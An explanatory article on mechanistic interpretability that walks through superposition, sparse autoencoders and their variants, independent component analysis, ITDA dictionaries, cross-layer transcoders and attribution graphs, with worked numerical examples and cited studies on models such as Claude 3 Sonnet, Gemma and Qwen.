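# Splitting a Language Model's Knowledge into Separate Components: Methods, Tests and Disputes

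## What it means to split a language model into parts

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its abilities, such as spelling, arithmetic and recalling who wrote a novel, all depend on one enormous collection of numbers produced by training. Decomposition means trying to divide those numbers, or the quantities the model computes with them, into parts simple enough to examine one at a time.

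The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare it to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software, where engineers take the object apart, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Researchers want the parts for practical reasons, such as watching a model for signs of dangerous reasoning, changing one behaviour by editing the numbers behind it, or predicting what the model will do in untested situations. These goals depend on dividing the model in the right places, because even a careful description of a badly chosen part may describe nothing that the model uses.

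### The machinery of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "so long and thanks for", and a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The usual measure of prediction error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token was "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the model had given "all" a probability of only 0.01, the loss would be about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters, most of which are weights, in small steps that lower the average loss. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters.

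Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length ranges from 512 in the original design to tens of thousands in some large models. The vector then passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks, each containing an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) use the term "residual stream" for this running total, which is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The residual stream does no processing itself, and the layers pass information to each other only through it. After the last block, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

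Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another's. An earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), illustrates this with "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At the word "it", the pronoun could still refer to the chicken (which was too tired) or the road (which was too wide), so a model should draw on both earlier words. Each attention head in a layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the values. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, running in parallel.

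The MLP layer handles each position separately. It commonly has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions (2,048 and 512 in the original transformer). In the simplest version, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries, then applies the ReLU function, which keeps the sum if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by this output and adds the result to the stream.

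Much of the disagreement about decomposition is over whether to split a model's weights or its activations. The weights stay the same whatever text the model processes, while the activations, the numbers computed at each layer, change with every token.

### Why the knowledge has no labelled places

Training does not assign each subject to a particular part of a language model. The model learns from the same prediction task that roses and dahlias are flowers, that the square root of 4 is 2 and that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*, and errors on any of these can lead to changes in the same weights. The methods it learns may also differ from human ones. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only afterwards.

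Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, which complicates the obvious approach of reading a model's neurons one by one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful. This reason doesn't apply to the coordinates of the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that touches it to compensate, without changing the model's behaviour. Attention heads are also polysemantic, according to Sharkey and colleagues, and whole layers are too coarse to serve as parts.

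The best-known explanation is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) assume that a model represents each feature, a property of its input, as a direction in activation space. They say that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily, and provisionally use it to mean a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. A space of n dimensions can contain only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. If features can overlap slightly, a model can therefore represent far more of them than it has dimensions. A neuron would then have to help represent many features at once.

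### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest case that shows the tradeoff is three features in a plane. Their directions have length 1 and are spaced 120 degrees apart: W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The toy model of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), stores the features by multiplying each direction by that feature's strength and adding the results. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with the feature's direction, adds the constant b, set to zero here, and applies ReLU. The interference between any two features is the dot product of their directions, which in this case is cos 120° = −0.5.

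| Strengths of features 1, 2, 3 | Stored activation | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, three features fit into two dimensions without error, because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When two equally strong features are active, each reads as half its strength. If one is much weaker than the other, it reads as zero. When all three are active at full strength, the activation is the same as when none are active.

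The scheme therefore helps only if features are rarely active together. Suppose each is active on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others. Then on about 95 per cent of the inputs where any feature is active, only one is, and the reading is exact. If each is active half the time, that share falls to 43 per cent. Elhage, Hume and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They gave a two-dimensional model five features to store. When the features were dense, meaning often active, the model kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity (each feature absent four times in five) it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five in a pentagon. A purely linear model never stores more features than it has dimensions, because without ReLU all interference counts as error.

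The example also shows why it is hard to recover feature strengths from an activation. Strengths of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1, 0.5) produce the same activation, because equal amounts of all three features cancel out. Choosing between them requires a further assumption, usually that the set with fewer active features is right.

It is still unclear how far real models fit this hypothesis. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* covers a paper that Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They examined the output layers of four families of open models, from roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found that every token had a vector, that the vectors overlapped, and that the overlap shrank in proportion to one over the model's width. This is good evidence about the output layer, where tens of thousands of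 tokens outnumber a few thousand dimensions, but weaker evidence about abstract features in the middle of a network, which nobody can count beforehand. Research on the network's own neurons has also challenged the hypothesis.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, so they don't prove it. Bricken and colleagues still found them after training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out. They explain that training can favour polysemantic neurons because they lower the loss. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, of which exactly one is present at a time and each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to A alone, the model predicts the next token perfectly when A is present and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average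 loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69.

### Ablation

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means switching it off, running the model again on the same input and seeing how the output changes. This is easy because the residual stream is a sum, so they can replace a single head's contribution with zeros and let the later layers work on what remains. A partial ablation scales the contribution down instead, say to half. If the probability of the right answer falls sharply, the component contributed to that answer.

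If removing a component doesn't change the output, the conclusion is less clear. The component may have been inactive on that input, or another component may do the same job. Suppose two heads each supply the same fact and either is enough. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both destroys the answer, so testing one component at a time would make both look useless. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, therefore requires that, on any given input, wholly or partly removing any combination of the components that the method labels unnecessary should not harm the output.

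### What a decomposition has to achieve

Researchers word their requirements differently, but four demands recur.

When put back together, the parts of a decomposed model should at least predict about as well as the original. A stricter requirement is that they also reflect how the model computes its predictions, since a multiplication table and a multiplication routine give the same products by different means. Bushnaq and colleagues want their components to sum to the model's weights, and they want any selection that includes the necessary components to reproduce the model's output.

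A decomposition should need few parts to explain what the model does on any one input. If explaining a single prediction takes most of the model, the explanation is hardly shorter than the model. This requirement assumes that networks do not use all their machinery on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same assumption, and point out that a network that did use all of it every time could not be decomposed into separable functional units.

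Researchers should be able to study each part separately. Bricken and colleagues argue that the space of a model's possible internal states grows exponentially with the model's size, so no one can search all of it. The solution is to use parts whose meaning does not depend on what the other parts are doing, a property that Elhage, Hume and colleagues call decomposability.

A person should also be able to understand each part. For Bricken and colleagues, this means that a person can describe what makes the part active and what it changes later in the network, and that the two descriptions agree. Bushnaq and colleagues ask instead that each component involve as little computational machinery as possible. This is easier to measure, but a part could be simple and still not correspond to any concept that people have. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives the example of a protein-folding network,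 which might use a chemical structure that chemists haven't discovered yet.

It is easy to meet some of these demands while failing others. Treating the whole model as one part gives a perfect match but explains nothing. If every input has its own part, only one part is ever active, but the result is a list of cases. Sharkey and colleagues warn that ever larger and sparser dictionaries of features tend towards such a list. Splitting the model into neurons matches it by construction, but the individual neurons are often hard to understand.

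### Three senses of "independent"

The demand for separate study hides an ambiguity, because people call parts independent in at least three senses.

Statistical independence concerns when parts are active. If one part is active on 10 per cent of tokens and another on 20 per cent, they are statistically independent when both are active on 2 per cent. Researchers often build this independence into toy models. In real text, Korean words and Korean place names tend to appear together, so the parts that represent them are not independent, but parts that are active together may still do different jobs.

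Causal independence means that removing one part doesn't change what the others do. Superposition makes this hard to achieve. In the plane above, if only feature 2 is active, with a reading of 1, ablating feature 1's direction (deleting everything in the activation that lies along it) lowers feature 2's reading to 0.75, even though feature 1 was never present. The two features can interfere even if they are statistically independent, because the interference comes from the angle between their directions.

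Behavioural independence means that removing one of a model's abilities, such as multiplication, leaves its other abilities intact. Even causally independent parts do not guarantee this. If multiplying numbers and understanding dates both rely on one component that represents digits, deleting every component that multiplication uses will also damage the model's understanding of dates.

### Where the natural parts might be

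Researchers who train sparse dictionaries treat features, which are directions in the model's activations, as its natural parts, although Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Others look for modules, which are groups of components that together handle a whole domain, such as mathematics or a particular language. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the parts should be pieces of the weights, because the weights and nonlinearities do the computing and the activations only pass through them. Other researchers hold that the neurons already in the architecture can be the parts, even if they are polysemantic, as long as they are interpreted in the right way. Still others prefer to build the parts in during training rather than look for them in a finished model. The designs that Sharkey and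 colleagues list include networks divided into "experts", only a few of which run on any token, and networks in which training forces most weights to zero.

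## Sparse dictionaries of activation features

The most widely used way to split a model starts from its activations. Its proponents hold that a model's knowledge is best described as a large dictionary of features, perhaps millions, with only a few active on any token. A sentence about San Francisco might activate features for the city, bridges and travel writing, while those for Arabic script or DNA sequences stay at zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that this picture combines the superposition hypothesis with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. If both are right, each activation is a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. The task is to recover the list, and then the weights for each activation.

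### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on activations recorded from a finished language model. The language model itself doesn't change. The SAE takes an activation x, a vector of d numbers, and processes it in two steps:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant (the bias) to each result, and applies a function σ, which is ReLU in the basic version. This gives m numbers, where m is much larger than d. Each number is the value of a latent, an entry in the dictionary that may or may not match a feature the model uses. (Anthropic's papers call the latents "features".) The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, which is one column of W_dec, and adds the results. The sum, x̂, is the SAE's reconstruction of x.

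Since many combinations of latents would rebuild the same activation, the loss has a second term that favours sparse ones:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' absolute values, and λ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. The number of active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but it changes in jumps, and gradient descent requires a quantity that changes smoothly.

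The three features in a plane from the previous section can serve as an example. Let the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec both be the three feature directions, set the biases to zero, and let λ be 0.2. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the encoder correctly outputs z = (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns the original activation, (1, 0), so the loss is only the penalty, 0.2.

Training can lower this loss by making the answer worse. If the encoder's biases fall to −0.1, latent 1 reads 0.9 and the reconstruction is (0.9, 0). The error is now 0.01, but the penalty has dropped to 0.18, for a total of 0.19. In general, when one latent of true strength a is active, (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2. The L1 penalty takes the same amount off every such latent, however strong it is, and removes any weaker than λ/2. This is the shrinkage that Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026),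 in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, describe as damaging the fidelity of the recovered concepts. (An SAE could also dodge the penalty by halving its latents and doubling its decoder directions, so Templeton and colleagues multiply each latent by the length of its direction before penalising it.)

The encoder can also miss a feature that is present. With the biases back at zero, it outputs 0.8, 0 and 0 for features with strengths of 1, 0.4 and 0, as in the earlier table. This leaves a squared error of 0.12. A search over combinations of latents could find the values 1, 0.4 and 0, which rebuild the activation exactly. Bricken and colleagues chose the one-step encoder anyway, partly because it runs easily on billions of activations. They also worried that a more powerful search might recover features that the model cannot read, since its own MLP layers work much like the encoder.

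### TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka

TopK autoencoders drop the L1 penalty, which shrinks the values of active latents. For each activation, they keep the k largest latents, set the others to zero, and train on reconstruction error alone. JumpReLU autoencoders instead learn a threshold θ for each latent and set values below it to zero, leaving values above it unchanged. In the original version, the penalty counts the active latents. Because this count and the latent values jump at the threshold, training uses an approximate gradient near it.

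The table applies each rule to four encoder outputs on two invented tokens. A shift of −0.1 before ReLU stands in for the effect of the L1 penalty.

| Encoder output before σ | ReLU, shifted by −0.1 | TopK, k = 2 | JumpReLU, θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0 | 1.0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0 |
| 1.0, 0.1, 0, −0.2 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0, 0.1, 0, 0 | 1.0, 0, 0, 0 |

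TopK preserves activation strengths but keeps two latents on both tokens, so it drops a substantial activation of 0.4 on one token and keeps an activation of 0.1 that may be noise on the other. JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary with the token.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, compared several autoencoder designs on a Llama model with about a billion parameters. When they replaced the model's activations with reconstructions, its predictions shifted more than twice as much with ReLU autoencoders as with TopK. They also counted over 3,000 interpretable latents for TopK and a little over 1,000 for ReLU. This second comparison is less fair because it included only contexts where a latent's value exceeded 15, which puts any method that shrinks values at a disadvantage.

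Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address feature splitting, in which broad latents tend to give way to several narrow ones as a dictionary grows. A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in a fixed order and is trained to minimize the sum of several reconstruction errors, for instance one using only the first 2,000 latents, one using the first 8,000 and one using all of them. Early latents therefore have to be useful without the later ones, which favors a broad feature such as Korean text in the early positions and leaves narrower ones such as Korean place names for later.

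### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and studied one with 4,096 most closely.

One of its latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98 per cent of those where its value is above 5. When the latent is barely active, Arabic's share is 25 per cent. The latent does not respond to some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", which activates a different latent. No single neuron responds to Arabic in the same way, and the neuron whose activity follows the latent most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

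An SAE is trained only on activations, so a latent could reflect a pattern in the text that the model never uses. To test this, Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic latent, and the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is stronger evidence than a list of matching texts, because the SAE was trained without information about the model's output. But they chose this latent partly because Arabic script is easy to define, so the result is weak evidence about the typical dictionary entry.

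Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activates most strongly almost exclusively on references to the bridge, and more weakly on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Many other latents respond to the same concept in several languages.

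Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 per cent of the latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest, which leaves roughly 12 million working latents out of 34 million. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so up to 35 per cent of it may lie outside the dictionary.

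### What the public dictionaries cover

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations, so public dictionaries describe models whose weights anyone can download. Neuronpedia, an open platform for browsing these dictionaries, lists Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models. That collection also includes transcoders, sparse networks that imitate what a layer does to its input. Neuronpedia also has SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and users can search more than 50 million latents and other vectors.

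In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team released TopK dictionaries for every layer of seven models with 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters. Each dictionary has between 32,000 and 128,000 latents, with 50 or 100 active at a time. Claude 3 Sonnet was studied at only one layer, but Anthropic's largest dictionary from 2024 has hundreds of times more latents than the widest of these. Almost none of the Qwen-Scope latents are dead, because an extra loss term brings inactive ones back into use.

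### The case for dictionaries

Proponents' best argument for SAEs is that researchers don't have to specify which concepts to look for. A researcher with labelled examples of a concept can search for that concept's direction, but she will find only the concepts she thought to label. An SAE needs only activations, which can be collected by running the model on any text, and the same method has worked on both a 512-neuron toy model and a commercial model. Templeton and colleagues also found that the SAE's loss fell predictably as they used more computing power for training, which let them plan the largest run in advance.

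Researchers can also use a latent to change what the model does. They add a multiple of its direction to the residual stream, h′ = h + αd, where a positive α amplifies the concept and a negative α suppresses it. The Qwen team tried this on a model that had begun to mix Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. They ranked the latents by activation, found a strongly active one for Chinese, and suppressed it, and the answer stayed in English. They also amplified a latent for classical Chinese while the model was continuing a modern story, and the model switched to a classical style. Neither change altered the model's weights. These two selected examples show that a latent can be used to control a model as well as describe it, but they don't show how often this works.

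Labels are needed again when someone wants a latent for a particular purpose. *Qwen-Scope* describes two ways to find one. The first compares average activations on texts with and without some property, which requires a labelled set of each. In the second, a language model describes every latent from the passages that activate it, and people search the descriptions.

Suppressing latents can also have unintended effects. Cheng and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and suppressed its three most active latents while the model worked through mathematics problems. The formatting of its formulas and final answers got worse each time. Suppressing one of the latents also made the model's reasoning longer and more repetitive. Because these latents were the most active overall, they may be unusually important to the model, and a latent for a narrow topic might be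 safer to suppress.

### Building the dictionary from examples

Training dictionaries takes a lot of computing power and storage. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) notes that the original Gemma Scope, built for Gemma 2, needed about 20 pebibytes of saved activations and over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. An SAE can also be larger than the model it describes. The largest SAEs for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 have almost 5 billion parameters, according to *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025).

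ITDA builds its dictionary from real model activations, without gradient training. Each entry is scaled to length 1 and labelled with the prompt and token it came from. To decompose a new activation, the method finds the entry that matches it best, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder for a fixed number of steps. If the remaining error exceeds a threshold, the method adds the activation to the dictionary.

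Suppose the dictionary holds (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), ITDA takes two steps, and the new activation is (1.2, 0.4). The activation's dot product is 1.2 with the first entry and 1.04 with the second, so ITDA subtracts 1.2 times the first, leaving (0, 0.4). It then subtracts 0.32 times the second, which leaves a squared error of about 0.06. The activation becomes a third entry if the threshold is 0.05, but not if it is 0.1.

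Leask and colleagues report that building an ITDA dictionary takes about 1 per cent of the time needed to train an SAE, because it requires a million tokens rather than hundreds of millions. This let them build dictionaries for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They tested accuracy on smaller models by feeding reconstructions back into the model and measuring its prediction loss. ITDA was about as good as SAEs or slightly worse on the Pythia models, but substantially worse on Gemma 2. Because ITDA's entries are pieces of text, researchers can also compare two models by checking which pieces appear in both dictionaries. They can't compare separately trained SAEs this way, because the latents have no built-in correspondence.

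Each label records where an entry came from, not what it means, so the labels are less informative than they look. An activation from the word "bridge" in a travel guide presumably combines information about the bridge, the genre and the sentence's grammar, which a dictionary is supposed to separate. ITDA also uses a step-by-step search, a kind of method that Bricken and colleagues feared might find structure the model can't use.

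### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) is an older statistical technique for separating mixed signals, such as voices recorded by several microphones in one room. Liu and Han apply it to activations, after scaling each one to length 1 so that a few very large ones don't dominate. They subtract the average activation, then whiten the data, which means rotating and stretching it until every coordinate has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. Whitened data stays white when rotated, so many sets of axes meet this condition. ICA picks the rotation whose coordinates are as non-Gaussian as possible, meaning their distributions look least like a bell curve. Sums of independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, so a direction whose distribution looks very different from one is a good candidate for a single, unmixed quantity.

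"Independent" here has the statistical sense, applied to the components' exact values and not only to when they are active. The components s₁ to s_d are independent if their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities:

p(s₁, …, s_d) = p(s₁) × … × p(s_d)

If components are statistically independent, knowing the value of one gives no information about the others. Independence is a stronger condition than lack of correlation, which only rules out a straight-line relationship between two components.

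Suppose two whitened coordinates take the values (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2) and (0, −√2) equally often. They are uncorrelated but not independent, since whenever one is nonzero the other is zero. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the four points into (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The coordinates are now independent, because each is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever the other is. They are also less Gaussian, since their excess kurtosis, a measure of a distribution's shape that is zero for a Gaussian, moves from −1 to −2.

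This example also shows that independence and sparsity are different goals. Before the rotation, only one coordinate was active at a time and the absolute values added up to 1.41. Afterwards, both are always active and the sum is 2. An L1 penalty would therefore favour the original axes, while ICA would favour the rotated ones. The two goals overlap more in language models, where many interpretable directions are near zero on most tokens and large on a few, which makes them both sparse and strongly non-Gaussian. Liu and Han found that the directions in public SAEs are much less Gaussian than random ones, even though nobody trained them to be.

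ICA does not produce fully independent components on real data. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) checks pairs of components using the average of sᵢ²sⱼ², which must be 1 if two components with a variance of 1 are independent. (In the example above, it is 0 before the rotation and 1 after.) Among ICA components of 300-dimensional word vectors, the pairs were uncorrelated, but many failed this test to varying degrees. Even perfect statistical independence would not make the components causally independent.

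ICA had a poor reputation in this field. An early Alignment Forum post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, reported that sparse coding outperformed it. Liu and Han argue that this reputation is partly due to standard software, which often fails to converge on language-model activations. With a million activations per layer and a strict stopping rule, it converged on 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Scaling the activations first and accepting a layer once 95 per cent of its components were stable raised that to 10. They also fitted ICA to activations from Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, and human annotators could label 142 of 150 randomly chosen components.

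Some of the components point in nearly the same direction as an SAE latent, but many have no close match. Components and latents can also activate differently on the same text. In a sentence about a visit to the bank, one GPT-2 component stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while the SAE latents mostly peaked on a single word or short span.

ICA's main limitation is that it finds at most d components in a d-dimensional space. If superposition is right and a model has many more features than dimensions, ICA cannot find them all. Liu and Han therefore recommend it as a first look that takes little compute, before the larger job of training an SAE. Big models still require a lot of memory, and the current software runs short at around 27 billion parameters, according to *Future projects*, a page on the project's website. Liu and Han have applied ICA only to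 token embeddings and the residual stream, which show what information is present at a layer. They suggest next fitting it to the outputs of attention and MLP layers, to study what each layer changes.

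## Tracing pathways between features

A dictionary of features describes what a model represents at one point, but not how the model computed those features or how it uses them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". SAEs at several layers might show active latents for Dallas, Texas, capital cities and Austin. The model could be working out the state and then recalling its capital, but it could also have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin, with the Texas latent active only because Texas is related to Dallas. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers need to know which features affect which others.

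### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used an earlier version of the idea in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, where they looked for small networks of SAE latents that are causally involved in a particular behaviour. Previous circuits had consisted of attention heads and neurons, which are often polysemantic. Marks and colleagues used their circuits to make a classifier generalise better, by ablating features that a person judged irrelevant to the task. They also found thousands of circuits without supervision, for behaviours that an automatic search had picked out.

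Tracing how one SAE latent affects another is difficult because an SAE only reconstructs an activation at one place. There may be an MLP layer full of polysemantic neurons between two SAEs, and the earlier latent affects the later one through those neurons' nonlinearities. Doubling the earlier latent doesn't necessarily double its effect, so no single number describes the connection exactly. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) added transcoders to avoid this problem. If attention patterns are treated as fixed, its method computes each latent's effect on later ones without a linear approximation.

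### Transcoders

A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output vector from the layer's input vector. Its latents can therefore take the place of the layer's neurons.

The latents of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can write to the output of their own MLP layer and of every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's main description of the method, define it as follows:

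aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ holds the values of that layer's latents, and ŷˡ is the predicted output of its MLP. Training minimises the squared prediction error, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens the chains because its latents can write to several layers. Models often amplify the same information across many layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer represents every repetition with a new latent. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen latents in a row, while the CLT merged them into latents in the first layer. The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other. The CLT's graph leaves this out, so it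 misrepresents the mechanism if the original model works that way.

CLTs also take a lot of compute to train, since each latent needs a decoder direction for every layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million latents for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on an H100 chip, and that training one with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

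### Putting the transcoders into the model

After training, researchers replace every MLP layer with the transcoder's output to get the replacement model, a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on an 18-layer research model, using only prompts where that model predicted the right token with less than 80 per cent confidence. With their largest CLT (10 million latents), the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's half the time.

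To study one prompt, they therefore add back, at each layer and token, the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and the scaling factors that normalise the model's vectors at the values the original model computed for that prompt. The model with these corrections is called the local replacement model. Its output is exactly the same as the original's, but only because the corrections force it to be, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

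### Computing an edge

An attribution graph shows the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the corrections (called error nodes) and the likely output tokens. With attention and scaling frozen, the input to each latent is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from a source latent s to a target latent t is

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

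w_{s→t} = Σ_l (d_sˡ)ᵀ Jˡ e_t

where a_s is the source's activation, d_sˡ is the direction it writes at layer l, and e_t is the direction the target reads. The matrix Jˡ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry a vector from the source to the target. The sum runs over the layers from the source's up to the one before the target's.

Suppose the prompt is "36+59=", the residual stream has two dimensions, and a layer-1 latent for "ends in 9" has an activation of 2 on the token "59". The latent writes (0.5, 0) at layer 1 and (0.3, 0.4) at layer 2, for a total of (0.8, 0.4). The target is a layer-3 latent for "6 + 9" on the "=" token, which reads the direction (1, 0.5). One attention head connects the two tokens. It gives "59" a weight of 0.6 and otherwise passes the vector on unchanged, so (0.48, 0.24) arrives at "=". The dot product with (1, 0.5) is 0.48 + 0.12 =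 0.6, which is w. Multiplying w by the activation of 2 gives an edge of 1.2.

Now suppose the "ends in 6" latent contributes 0.9 and an error node contributes −0.3. The target's total input is 1.8. If its JumpReLU threshold is 1, it is active with a value of 1.8. Without the "ends in 9" latent the input would be 0.6, and without the "ends in 6" latent it would be 0.9. Both are below the threshold, so the target is active only when both digit latents contribute.

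### Pruning, grouping and testing

A short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to add up to one. In the example, 1.2, 0.9 and −0.3 become shares of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If the "6 + 9" latent supplies 40 per cent of the input to the answer, the "ends in 9" latent has an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 along that path. Its total influence is the sum over all its paths. Keeping only the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

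The researchers then group similar latents by hand. In one prompt, the model completes the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group". Three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers treat the three as one. Grouping also compensates for feature splitting. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no latent was active on all twelve. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed, so the simplified diagrams depend on human judgement.

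The last step is to test the graph in the original model. Researchers change the values of a group of latents, often by flipping their sign, apply the resulting change to the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, and let the rest of the model run. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, suppressed the Dallas latents, which weakened the Texas latents but hardly changed those that promote naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with California ones from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

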